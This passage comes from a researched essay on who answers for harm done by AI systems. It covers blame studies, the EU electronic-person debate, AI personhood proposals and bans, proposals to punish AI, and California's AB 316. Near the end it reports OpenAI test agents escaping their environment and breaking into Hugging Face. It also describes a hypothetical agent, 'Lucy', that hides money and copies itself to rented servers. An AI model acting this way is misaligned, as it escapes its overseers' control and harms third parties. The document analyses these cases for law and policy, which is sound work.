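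Studies disagree about whether people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. Joo found that they do, and earlier experiments with robots, summarised in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, suggest the same. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no connection. This disagreement, too, is probably due to different questions. Joo asked about the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used in daily life. Someone may think that a chatbot has no mind and still suspect that a system that deletes a neighbour's files has one.

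### How strong is the pull to blame machines?

All the experiments on blame used short invented stories, which people read alone on a screen, usually for a few dollars or less. Nobody heard a witness, saw a grieving family or had to persuade another juror. Deliberation could reduce blame leakage, if one juror pointed out that a company ought to answer for its own product, but it could also make a small bias larger. Franklin and colleagues argue that when people adopt the majority view of those around them, which party most people blame matters more than the margin, but they did not test this on groups.

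Many of the samples were small. Avery's crash results come from about thirty people for each version of the question. The figures on blame leakage come from 74 people, all graduates, and no other experiment has yet repeated them. The shrinking gap in the studies by Awad and colleagues shows that such effects can weaken in a larger and more typical sample.

The evidence does not show that people generally tend to blame machines. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 64 per cent of participants assigned no fault to the AI in either story, even though it was on the list and central to the plot. When a human and an AI did the same thing in the bank story, people blamed the human more. The main exception is the car that crashes with nobody else to blame, and the difference there was small. People who blame a machine do not necessarily want to punish it, since one can also blame a forest fire.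 Other researchers have asked about punishment directly.

The evidence that people blame an AI is better for cases where it chose the harmful act itself, as in the bank story and the deleted data. Companies are letting their systems make more choices of this kind, so jurors may blame AI more often in future. For now, a company that wants to avoid blame would probably do better to blame the driver or the user than its own software.

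## The European proposal to make robots legal persons

Juries cannot assign fault to an AI system today, but in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become legal persons and pay for the harm they do. The idea no longer has official support in Europe, but it has new defenders, who worry about AI agents that nobody owns.

### Paragraph 59(f)

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), Parliament asked the Commission to study "all possible legal solutions" for damage caused by robots and listed six in paragraph 59. The last, 59(f), was to make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was a long-term option, and Parliament stated that for the time being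 a human had to be responsible.

Parliament made the proposal because of the responsibility gap, which it thought could arise when a robot makes its own decisions and causes harm, since the traditional rules might not identify anyone who has to pay.

The other five options were about how to pay for damage. The makers or owners of some robots would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a fund would pay for damage that insurance didn't cover. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have limited liability. Each robot would have a number in a public register, where anyone could look up its fund, the contributors, and the limits on what the fund would pay for damage to property.

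Even without the name, these options came close to electronic personality, because a registered robot with its own fund, whose backers can lose only a limited amount, already resembles a small company. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, so the plan would not have covered the software agents that now write code and move money.

### Two refusals and a change of mind

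Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against the idea in March 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by April, when Euronews (2018) quoted its description of electronic personality as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The signatories also complained that science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of robots. They had some grounds, since the resolution begins by mentioning Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague.

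The letter's best legal argument, which UP' Magazine quotes, was that a legal person needs human beings to represent and direct it. That is true of companies, but it doesn't rule out electronic persons, because a law could appoint a human representative for each robot. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and people act on its behalf. It is harder to explain why a human who directs a robot should not simply pay for the harm it does.

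The Commission's own Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also considered the question. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), concluded that people and existing legal persons, such as companies, can and should answer for harm caused by even fully autonomous systems. If the law left a gap, the group favored new duties for them over a new category of legal person.

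One of the experts' examples is a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have to pay under vicarious liability. The experts thought it should pay for harm caused by the robot on the same terms. This is a good answer to Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for compensation.

For machines that operate in public and can do serious damage, such as cars and drones, the experts recommended strict liability for whoever has most control over the risk. The owner of a self-driving car decides when and where it goes, but the manufacturer's software sets the route and speed, so it may be better to hold the manufacturer liable.

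In October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Parliament now considered legal personality for AI unnecessary, reasoning that harm by an AI system nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with it. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. For other AI systems, courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved it had taken proper care. Parliament also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. The change on legal personality was smaller than it looks, since in 2017 Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider electronic persons.

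The Commission did not take up this plan. It proposed a weaker directive on AI liability in 2022, then announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Another of Parliament's requests, a revision of the Product Liability Directive, did become law. The original 1985 directive made producers strictly liable for defective products, but victims had to prove the defect and that it caused their injury, and it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive of 2024 covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Developers can also be liable for defects they introduce later through updates. A court may presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult for the victim.

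The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose savings an AI agent had lost in bad trades. People with such losses still depend on contracts and national liability rules.

### One million euros and five million in harm

The main objection to electronic persons is that companies could use them to avoid liability. Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to control its warehouse robots. The law makes the AI a legal person, solely liable for what it does, and the company gives it €1 million. The AI then steers a robot into a fuel tank, and the fire does €5 million of damage to the neighbours.

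| Rule | The neighbours receive | The neighbours bear | The company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company answers for the AI | €5m | Nothing | €5m |
| Only the AI is liable | €1m | €4m | €1m |
| Only the AI is liable, but it has €4m of insurance | €5m | Nothing | €1m, plus premiums |
| The AI is liable first, and the company pays the rest | €5m | Nothing | €5m |

If only the AI is liable, the neighbours can recover at most its €1 million, much as a slave's value limited what a victim could recover under noxal surrender. The AI cannot pay for the other four-fifths of the damage, and the company loses only what it chose to put in, which could have been less. The AI might also have spent the money before the neighbours won their case, and a court cannot threaten it with prison as it might threaten a bankrupt who hides assets.

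Courts can make a company's owners pay what it owes, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they seldom do. In the 1980s a group of governments used the International Tin Council to support the world price of tin. The price collapsed, and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the governments in England and lost, because their contracts were with the Council, which was a separate legal person.

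The shield would also give the company less reason to be careful. Suppose a safety system costing €100,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of the fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. It would prevent an average of €150,000 of damage a year, so it would be worth buying. But a company that can lose only €1 million would save an average of just €30,000 a year with the system, so it probably wouldn't buy it.

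Defenders of electronic persons can reply that the law could require each AI to hold enough capital or insurance. Insurance would cost much less. If a thousand companies each ran an AI with a 1 per cent yearly chance of doing €5 million of damage, they would have to set aside €5 billion in total to cover every AI in full. Insuring them all would cost about €50 million a year, plus the insurers' expenses. Insurance could also make the company careful again. An insurer that covered the other €4 million could charge €120,000 a year less to a company with the safety system. Together with the €30,000, that saving would make the system worth buying. But this depends on insurers being able to tell which systems are safe, and in 2020 Parliament noted that they had little data on AI risks.

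They can also point to companies, which are artificial persons whose shareholders can lose only what they invested. When a company goes bankrupt, its victims may go unpaid too, and most people accept this because limited liability encourages investment. Electronic personality would not create a wholly new danger, since the delivery company could get much the same protection today by putting the AI into a subsidiary with €1 million. But the delivery company's shareholders already have limited liability, and an electronic person would give them a second layer of it without bringing in any new investors.

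The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies answered all of these replies by considering a self-driving car that was liable instead of its operator. Somebody would have to give the car assets or pay for its insurance. If the money ran out, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car and try to pierce "the electronic veil". If there was always enough money, the car's legal personality would be a formality, because victims would be no better off than under ordinary liability and insurance. This argument seems decisive wherever an owner or operator is known and can pay.

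### Agents that nobody owns

It is less convincing if nobody can find the owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it does some harm. In other versions, the owner hides behind anonymous shell companies, or the agent grew out of open-source code by contributors around the world. Three of the four researchers work solely at the AI developer Google DeepMind. All four assume that the few companies behind the underlying language models are already accountable, and concentrate on the agents that people build from those models.

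They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could have a duty to pay for harm without a right to vote. They do not ask whether the AI is conscious or rational.

Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their main precedent. A court can arrest and sell a ship when its owner is abroad or unknown, and they suggest that it could likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. To ensure there was something to seize, they would revive the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman owner gave a slave to do business with and that limited the owner's liability. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. If it did harm, it could lose its registration, and banks, computing services and other agents would then refuse to deal with it.

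They considered a simpler rule, which would require every AI to have a human or a company as its registered sponsor. They rejected it because sponsors die or disappear, and the remaining sponsors may argue that they could not control what the AI did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a founder who staffs a company entirely with AI agents and leaves them unsupervised. It may be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for what the agents do. But legislators can solve this by making the founder liable regardless of control. Under a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, the companies behind AI agents would be liable if the agents hacked into other people's systems.

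That leaves the owners who are dead or untraceable. Dead owners are less of a problem than Leibo and colleagues suggest, because their property normally passes to their heirs or, if there are none, to the state. But the heirs may not know they have inherited an AI agent, and a register of owners would help with that.

The case for making the agent itself answerable is strongest when its owner can't be traced, but an agent may be harder to seize and sell than a ship. A ship is one large object that has to enter a harbour, and a court can sell it for a good price. An agent can copy itself to another server, and its software may be worth nothing to a buyer. Leibo and colleagues compare this danger to a "phoenix company", which a debtor sets up to carry on the business of one that has collapsed under its debts. They propose permanent digital identities and restrictions on the descendants of a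 punished agent. Those measures can work on agents that need to deal with law-abiding businesses, but a criminal who wants to stay anonymous will not register an agent.

Courts could seize ships without letting them own property. The *Malek Adhel* was a defendant, but it could not have held a bank account or sued anyone. Similarly, a court could freeze an AI agent's digital wallet as the property of an unknown owner, and order the company that rents out its server to switch it off. The analogy with ships therefore supports new powers of seizure better than it supports full legal personality.

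Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, acknowledges that nobody has yet documented an agent escaping its owner in this way. Lopez runs the AI Rights Institute, which campaigns for a legal framework for such agents, and imagines one called Lucy that moves money into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez thinks current technology would allow this. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, California knew whom to sue. Engineers are also working on ways to trace agents. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, launched the Agent Name Service, which is meant to show who is behind an agent, much as security certificates do for websites.

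### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend AI personhood less as a way to pay victims than as a way to prevent war between humans and future AI systems that match human abilities and have their own goals. They argue that the two sides would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as companies can.

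An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose that property and contracts allow the two sides to trade, which gives each of them 2 more as long as there is peace. Each side now gets 5 from peace, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. And if an AI became powerful enough to get 6 from attacking a peaceful opponent, it would do better by attacking, even though it would lose the trade.

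Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI that had earned the €1 million itself, and wanted it for some purpose of its own, would have a reason to avoid the warehouse fire. Money that a company had deposited in the AI's name might not matter to it. As Leibo and colleagues put the argument, a fine cannot deter an AI that has no property to lose. Letting AIs earn and own property is probably the best answer to the claim that punishing them is pointless. But an AI that will lose its whole €1 million anyway has no further financial reason to prefer €5 million of damage to €50 million. Deterrence also requires an AI that cares about its future wealth, and a company that wants to sell an obedient assistant has little reason to build one.

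Other scholars still reject AI personhood. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must ultimately fall on human beings or existing legal persons, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They also reject the view that AI systems are mere tools. They think the right rule depends on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is. They would apply ordinary fault-based liability to some systems and strict liability to others, and have regulators ban some uses. A ban is a plausible policy for agents designed to run without any responsible owner, but it would not compensate the victims of somebody who ignored it.

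### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first such law to Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator. She warned her colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then barred personhood for AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Liebman, a law professor who directs an animal-justice programme, objects that these laws fit neither of the main theories of legal personhood. Utah's sponsor said his bill limited personhood to human beings, "and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in both states. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood to companies as well, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person".

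*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, concludes that legislators in these debates used genetics as their test of personhood, as they had earlier done with embryos. The debates had little to do with who pays for accidents.

Bills in Ohio and Missouri deal with liability directly.

| State | Status | Who is liable for harm by an AI |
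|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | The ban names nobody, so ordinary liability rules apply |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | The ban names nobody, so ordinary liability rules apply |
| Ohio, H.B. 469 | Bill, introduced in September 2025 | The owner or user; the developer or manufacturer if a defect caused the harm |
| Missouri, HB 1746 | Bill, similar to one from 2025 | The owner or user; the developer or manufacturer if a defect caused the harm |

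In April 2026 Liebman counted only Idaho and Utah as having enacted such bans. The Ohio bill dates from 23 September 2025 (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from owning property, running a company or marrying, and would void any attempt to hold it liable. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would also void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI. California has already enacted AB 316, which bans a similar defence.

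The Ohio bill is not entirely clear about whether developers are liable for misuse. It defines an "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, which seems to include the developer, and makes owners liable even when somebody misuses the system. But it also protects developers from liability for misuse unless they were negligent or the design was defective. A court would have to decide which rule prevails when a customer uses a well-designed agent to commit fraud.

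Neither bill would fully prevent the problem that critics saw in electronic persons. If the delivery company put its AI into a subsidiary with $1 million, the subsidiary would be the owner, and victims of a $5 million fire would still be $4 million short. To get money from the parent company under Ohio's bill, they would have to prove that it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying, had used the corporate structure to deflect liability, or had controlled the AI's risks while using layers of companies to shield itself. Missouri's bill has the same three grounds, and even if victims prove one, the court does not have to make the parent pay.

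## Proposals to convict and punish AI systems

The bills in Ohio and Missouri are about who pays when an AI system does harm. A criminal conviction also condemns the offender, and some legal scholars have asked whether courts should convict the AI itself. In 2015 Swiss police took a program called Random Darknet Shopper into custody. Its creators gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace, and a gallery exhibited its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and apparently everything else except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch start from this case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and ask who would be guilty if nobody could have foreseen such a purchase.

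### Hallevy's three models

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI. He set out three models of criminal liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010).

Hallevy describes three models of criminal liability for crimes involving AI. Under the first, perpetration via another, a person who programs an AI to steal is guilty of the theft, just as an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty and the child is not. The second, natural probable consequence, covers crimes that a programmer or user did not intend but should have foreseen, whether they were merely careless or had set the AI to commit a different crime. Under the third, direct liability, the AI itself is guilty if it meets every requirement of the offence, including the mental ones. Hallevy sees no real legal difference between convicting an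 AI and convicting a company, which courts already do.

Under the first two models, courts convict humans, and existing law mostly covers these cases. It can even cover some harm that nobody could foresee. In America, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder. Abbott and Sarch suggest a similar crime for hackers whose AI unexpectedly shuts down an electrical grid while stealing money. Direct liability matters only when there is no guilty human to convict.

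### A crime without a criminal

Abbott and Sarch use the term Hard AI Crime for a case in which an AI does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but nobody behind it is criminally at fault, or a court could not feasibly trace the fault to anyone. They imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to buy radioactive material on the dark web, and has it delivered to student housing. Students die, even though the programmers and Harvard had taken reasonable care.

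Their strongest argument for convicting the program is that a conviction would do some good where the law otherwise does nothing. It would officially condemn what happened to the students, which might comfort their families. If most people blamed the program and the courts ignored that view, the public might also lose respect for the criminal law. Today's AI systems would not respond to the threat of punishment, but their developers and owners would, because they could lose a valuable system.

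The deterrence argument is weaker than it looks. These programmers had already guarded against everything they could reasonably foresee. The threat of losing the program might make them test it for longer, but so would a duty to pay for the deaths, which would also give the families some money. The developer's loss from forfeiting the program would depend on the program's value, not the number of students who died, much as a deodand depended on the value of the cart.

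Most crimes also require a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Abbott and Sarch suggest ways around this. A court could attribute the mental state of the people behind the AI to the AI, as it attributes an employee's to a company, but in a Hard AI Crime those people have no guilty state of mind to attribute. Legislators could also create offences for AI that require no mental state. This would be unfair to humans, but it would not wrong AI systems if, as Abbott and Sarch assume, they have no feelings or interests. Such offences might, however, make a criminal conviction mean less.

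The third way is to define mental states by behaviour. Under this definition, a self-driving car intends to hit a pedestrian if it looks for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusts its course accordingly. It knows a fact if it consistently acts as though the fact were practically certain. These tests could work in principle, since they don't depend on consciousness. But they might produce an odd result at Harvard. The program there intended to buy radioactive material but did nothing to make anyone's death more likely, so a court could convict it of an illegal purchase but not of killing anyone.

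Another objection is that a machine cannot deserve punishment. Abbott and Sarch answer that legal guilt is less demanding than moral guilt. A company that learns its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and carries on, shows too little regard for interests that the law protects. An AI that can take account of those interests, but acts as if they did not matter, could show the same disregard. Abbott and Sarch respond to the claim that some human is always at fault if one looks hard enough by saying that making every momentary lapse a crime would be intolerably invasive. They accept that punishing an AI would hurt innocent owners, but point out that imprisoning a parent also hurts innocent children.

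### Sentencing software that can be copied

An AI system that owns nothing could not pay a fine, so its developer or deployer would have to pay it. A court can already fine a company without convicting the AI system.

Shutting the AI down is difficult when it exists in many copies. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a customer-service agent, and one of them cheats a customer out of $5,000. If a court has that copy deleted, the company can start an identical one within minutes, and the new copy would presumably do the same thing in the same circumstances. If the court has every copy deleted, along with the underlying model, the company might lose an asset worth $100 million over a $5,000 fraud. If the model's files are public, other people will still have copies that no court can find.

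Retraining is the most sensible sentence, because it could change how all 10,000 copies behave. Abbott and Sarch also think that reprogramming an AI is less likely to harm innocent people than destroying it. But retraining is more like a product recall than a punishment. A regulator could order it without proving that the AI had a guilty mind, and the developer would have to carry it out.

Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agent that did harm could lose its registration. This may suit software better than deletion, because the ban would apply to an identity rather than a file and so could cover every copy that traded under the same registration.

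### A responsible person instead

In the end, Abbott and Sarch decide against convicting AI. An AI system would need some form of legal personality, if only to bear duties, and courts would need difficult expert evidence about how each system works. Abbott and Sarch also worry about "rights creep". American companies started with limited rights and have since won constitutional protection for political spending, and AI systems might gain rights in the same way. As of 2019 there had been no high-profile Hard AI Crime, so they saw little reason to take these risks.

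They would rather create new crimes for humans, such as failing to test or monitor an AI responsibly, and give every AI a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner, then the developer if there was no owner, then the user if nobody could identify the developer. The Responsible Person would have a duty to supervise the AI and could be convicted for neglecting that duty. A company that chose one of its own staff would have to choose an executive, to stop it setting up a junior employee as the "fall guy", so Uber could not have named Rafaela Vasquez.

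This leaves part of the gap open. If the Responsible Person for the Harvard program had supervised it carefully, nobody would be guilty of the students' deaths. Abbott and Sarch consider convicting that person anyway, but they have serious reservations about punishing people who have done nothing wrong. They suggest a fund for the victims, modelled on an American programme that taxes vaccines to compensate the few people they injure. This seems right, since the families need money and no human in this case deserves prison. Senators Hawley and Murphy's 2026 bill likewise puts the burden on companies.

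### The retribution gap

The families might still want to see somebody punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that there will often be no appropriate target for punishment. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but they lack the kind of mind that could deserve punishment. For the reason Matthias gave, their makers often won't deserve it either. Even if the makers were somewhat careless, the blame may be spread so thinly over a large team that no member deserves the punishment a death seems to call for.

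This goes beyond Matthias's responsibility gap, which Danaher reads as mainly a question of who will pay. Strict liability, vicarious liability or insurance can settle that question, but none of them makes anyone deserve to suffer.

Danaher relies on experiments by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley for the claim that people want retribution. Participants often said that punishment should deter crime, but set penalties according to what the offender deserved. The experiments concerned human offenders, so they do not show how strongly people want retribution against machines.

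A believer in retribution could say there is no gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped it. Danaher agrees, but thinks the unsatisfied wish to punish is dangerous because it may lead to scapegoating. An angry public might demand a heavy sentence for a programmer or front-line operator who had only a small part in the harm.

The robot could also become the scapegoat. In studies that Danaher cites, people blamed robots more when the robots looked human and less when they explained what they were doing. A company that wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to build humanlike robots that don't explain their actions. Danaher finds this especially worrying where the company is at fault. He also considers making senior managers answer for their robots, as commanders answer for their troops. If the rule were clear in advance, managers would have accepted the risk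 by entering the business. However, he warns that such rules can clash with people's intuitions.

### Revenge on the robot

Mulligan (2018) suggests in *Revenge against Robots* that punishing a robot may be what its victims need. She imagines a society in which a generous charity pays injured pedestrians quickly and in full, while the drivers who hit them face no consequences. Many of the victims would still feel the lack of what Mulligan calls satisfaction, by which she means restoring the victim's standing relative to the wrongdoer.

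Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns from unusual experiences to break windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its model does this, and its programmers cannot explain it. Mulligan argues that the robot is the most direct cause of the damage, so being angry with it is as rational as being angry with a dog that bites the mailman. She doesn't claim that the robot is morally guilty. In her view, if it can no more deserve anything than a rock can, it doesn't deserve to be spared either, and what matters is whether punishing it helps the victim.

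Some of Mulligan's own evidence suggests that punishing a robot may not help its victim much. In one experiment, revenge satisfied people when the offender understood why he was suffering, which a robot may be unable to do. In another, punishing somebody made people dwell on the offence for longer. Mulligan's solution is a formal procedure in which an authority publicly recognises the wrong, but a court could do that without punishing the robot. She notes that courts sometimes award a token sum, such as the $1 that the singer Taylor Swift won from a DJ who had groped her, because the plaintiff mostly wants a public finding. A similar finding against the robot's manufacturer, if it was at fault, would probably help the victim more than smashing the robot.

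Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, tested how satisfying it is to punish a machine. People were willing to do it, but felt that it achieved less justice than punishing a human. This suggests that a robot is a poor substitute when a human is at fault. It does not refute Mulligan, because her example has no guilty human, and punishing the robot may be better than punishing nobody.

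Mulligan also worries about innocent owners, who could lose an expensive robot over minor damage. She compares this with civil forfeiture, the procedure under which Tina Bennis lost her car.

### Do people want to punish AI?

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 Americans. Each participant read about one harmful act in medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants rated the culprit on a four-point scale that, judging by the averages, ran from 0 to 3.

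| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines moderately, although they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions. They wanted to punish the humans much more. The scale measured how much punishment people wanted, but not what kind.

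Participants who read about a machine also rated whether punishing it would work, on a five-point scale with 0 as neutral. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages. They were against giving machines physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues treat as a condition of criminal punishment. Only reform had a positive average (0.55), because people thought a machine could learn from its mistakes. A smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

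Lima and colleagues conclude that people contradict themselves by wanting to punish AI systems while doubting that punishment would work. This is partly right, but averages exaggerate the contradiction. Participants who wanted more punishment also tended to believe more strongly that it would achieve deterrence (a correlation of 0.34) and retribution (0.28), and many participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all.

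Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish a machine because they hope to reform it, but that hope and the wish to punish were practically uncorrelated in their own data (−0.02). They found no sign that people wanted to punish the machine instead of the humans behind it. Participants also held its manufacturer, supervisor and other associates responsible and wanted to punish them. Like Carro and Lagnado's participants, however, they did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

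It is unclear what would satisfy victims. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research in psychology, law and other fields and found large holes in it. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI falls short of what the public expects, whether or not the law punishes AI.

### Pigs and programs

These scholars propose purposes close to those that historians find in the animal trials. Hanging a pig was supposed to teach owners to lock up their animals, and convicting a program, in Abbott and Sarch's account, would teach developers to be careful. In both cases the lesson would come mostly from the owner's loss. The trials also showed a shaken community that justice was still in force, which resembles the public condemnation that Abbott and Sarch describe and the formal procedure that Mulligan wants. One difference is that the public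 could watch an animal's execution, such as the hanging of a sow from an oak at Savigny, but would see nothing when a file was deleted.

The comparison fails mainly because software can be copied and changed. Hanging the sow prevented her from killing another child, but deleting one copy of a program doesn't remove the danger from the others. No court could change the behavior of all the pigs in Burgundy, whereas retraining can correct every copy of a program that the developer controls.

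An AI's developer also has more control over it than Jehan Bailly had over his sow. Bailly could have penned her in, but he had not designed her and could not have altered her nature. A developer trains its AI, tests it and can change it afterwards, so a trial of the AI alone would leave out the party with the most control. Punishing the AI might also hurt the developer less than punishing the sow hurt Bailly, who lost all seven of his pigs. A developer that lost one copy of a program would lose almost nothing.

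## California: the ban on blaming the AI and the lawsuit against OpenAI

A company can try to avoid liability by arguing that its AI acted alone. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could pay full fare to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he claimed it, the airline refused, because passengers had to apply before the flight.

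According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link from the chatbot to the correct policy, and it also, in effect, treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. He thought it obvious that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

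If Rivers had accepted the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, Moffatt would have had a claim only against the chatbot, which owned nothing and could not be sued.

### What AB 316 forbids

California's AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". California passed the law even though the committee's analysis gave no example of a defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI.

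The ban covers developers, companies that adapt someone else's model, deployers and ordinary users, with no exception for small businesses. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include chatbots, coding agents and the software in a self-driving car. But the ban applies only to defendants in civil cases (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*). It does not stop anyone from blaming an AI in a criminal trial.

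The ban also seems to cover front-line operators. If a patient sued a nurse over a missed alarm, the nurse would count as having "used" the monitoring software and could not plead that it had caused the harm autonomously. She could still show that the hospital had given her too many screens to watch, because defendants may present evidence about the fault of any other person or entity. They also keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

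These exceptions were not in the version the Senate committee considered in June 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee's staff replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The final text explicitly protects evidence on all three. This amendment probably changed the bill's meaning very little, but it made it harder for a judge to read the ban too broadly.

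Suppose an accountant in Fresno lets an AI agent tidy a client's folders, and the agent deletes records that cost $40,000 to rebuild. The client sues her for negligence. AB 316 bars her from arguing that the agent caused the loss on its own, since nobody told it to delete anything. She can still argue that she had tested the agent on copies of the folders for six months without losing a file, and that a careful accountant would not have expected it to delete any. If the jury agrees, she was not negligent and owes nothing. She can also show that the client ignored her advice to keep backups. If the jury finds her negligent but assigns 25 per cent of the fault to the client, he collects $30,000.

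The accountant could use much of the same evidence for the plea that AB 316 bars and the one it allows, but under AB 316 the jury mainly has to decide how careful she was. If she could simply blame the agent, it would not matter how carefully she had tested it. Similarly, Air Canada could not have blamed an autonomous chatbot in California, but it could still have argued that Moffatt should have followed the link.

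The ban can also affect how much money a victim gets. If the jury could assign 60 per cent of the fault to the agent, and each party paid only its own share, the client would lose $24,000 because the agent has no money. Defendants in California can shift fault only to another "person or entity", and an AI system is presumably neither. But AB 316 does not prevent blame leakage, since the accountant's lawyer may still encourage the jury to move the agent's share to the client.

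The Act also does not close the responsibility gap. If nobody could have foreseen the deletion and the only claim is negligence, the client bears the whole loss, like the family of a Babylonian killed by an ox with no known history of goring. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged that the bill would not make a victim's case easier to prove. Another, the Organization for Social Media Safety, mainly had the sensible but modest aim of avoiding decades of litigation over whether companies could blame their AI.

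AB 316 also has no formula for dividing fault between the accountant and the agent's developer. Colorado's 2026 rule covers how fault is divided between developers and deployers. It addresses companies that try to escape blame by blaming each other instead of the AI.

### "Rogue" agents and the company that ran them

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

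Journalists often called the agents "rogue". Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, wrote of models "going rogue", while CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) put the word in quotation marks. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects that such language makes software sound like an employee who ignored company policy, and that it leaves out who gave the software the power to do harm.

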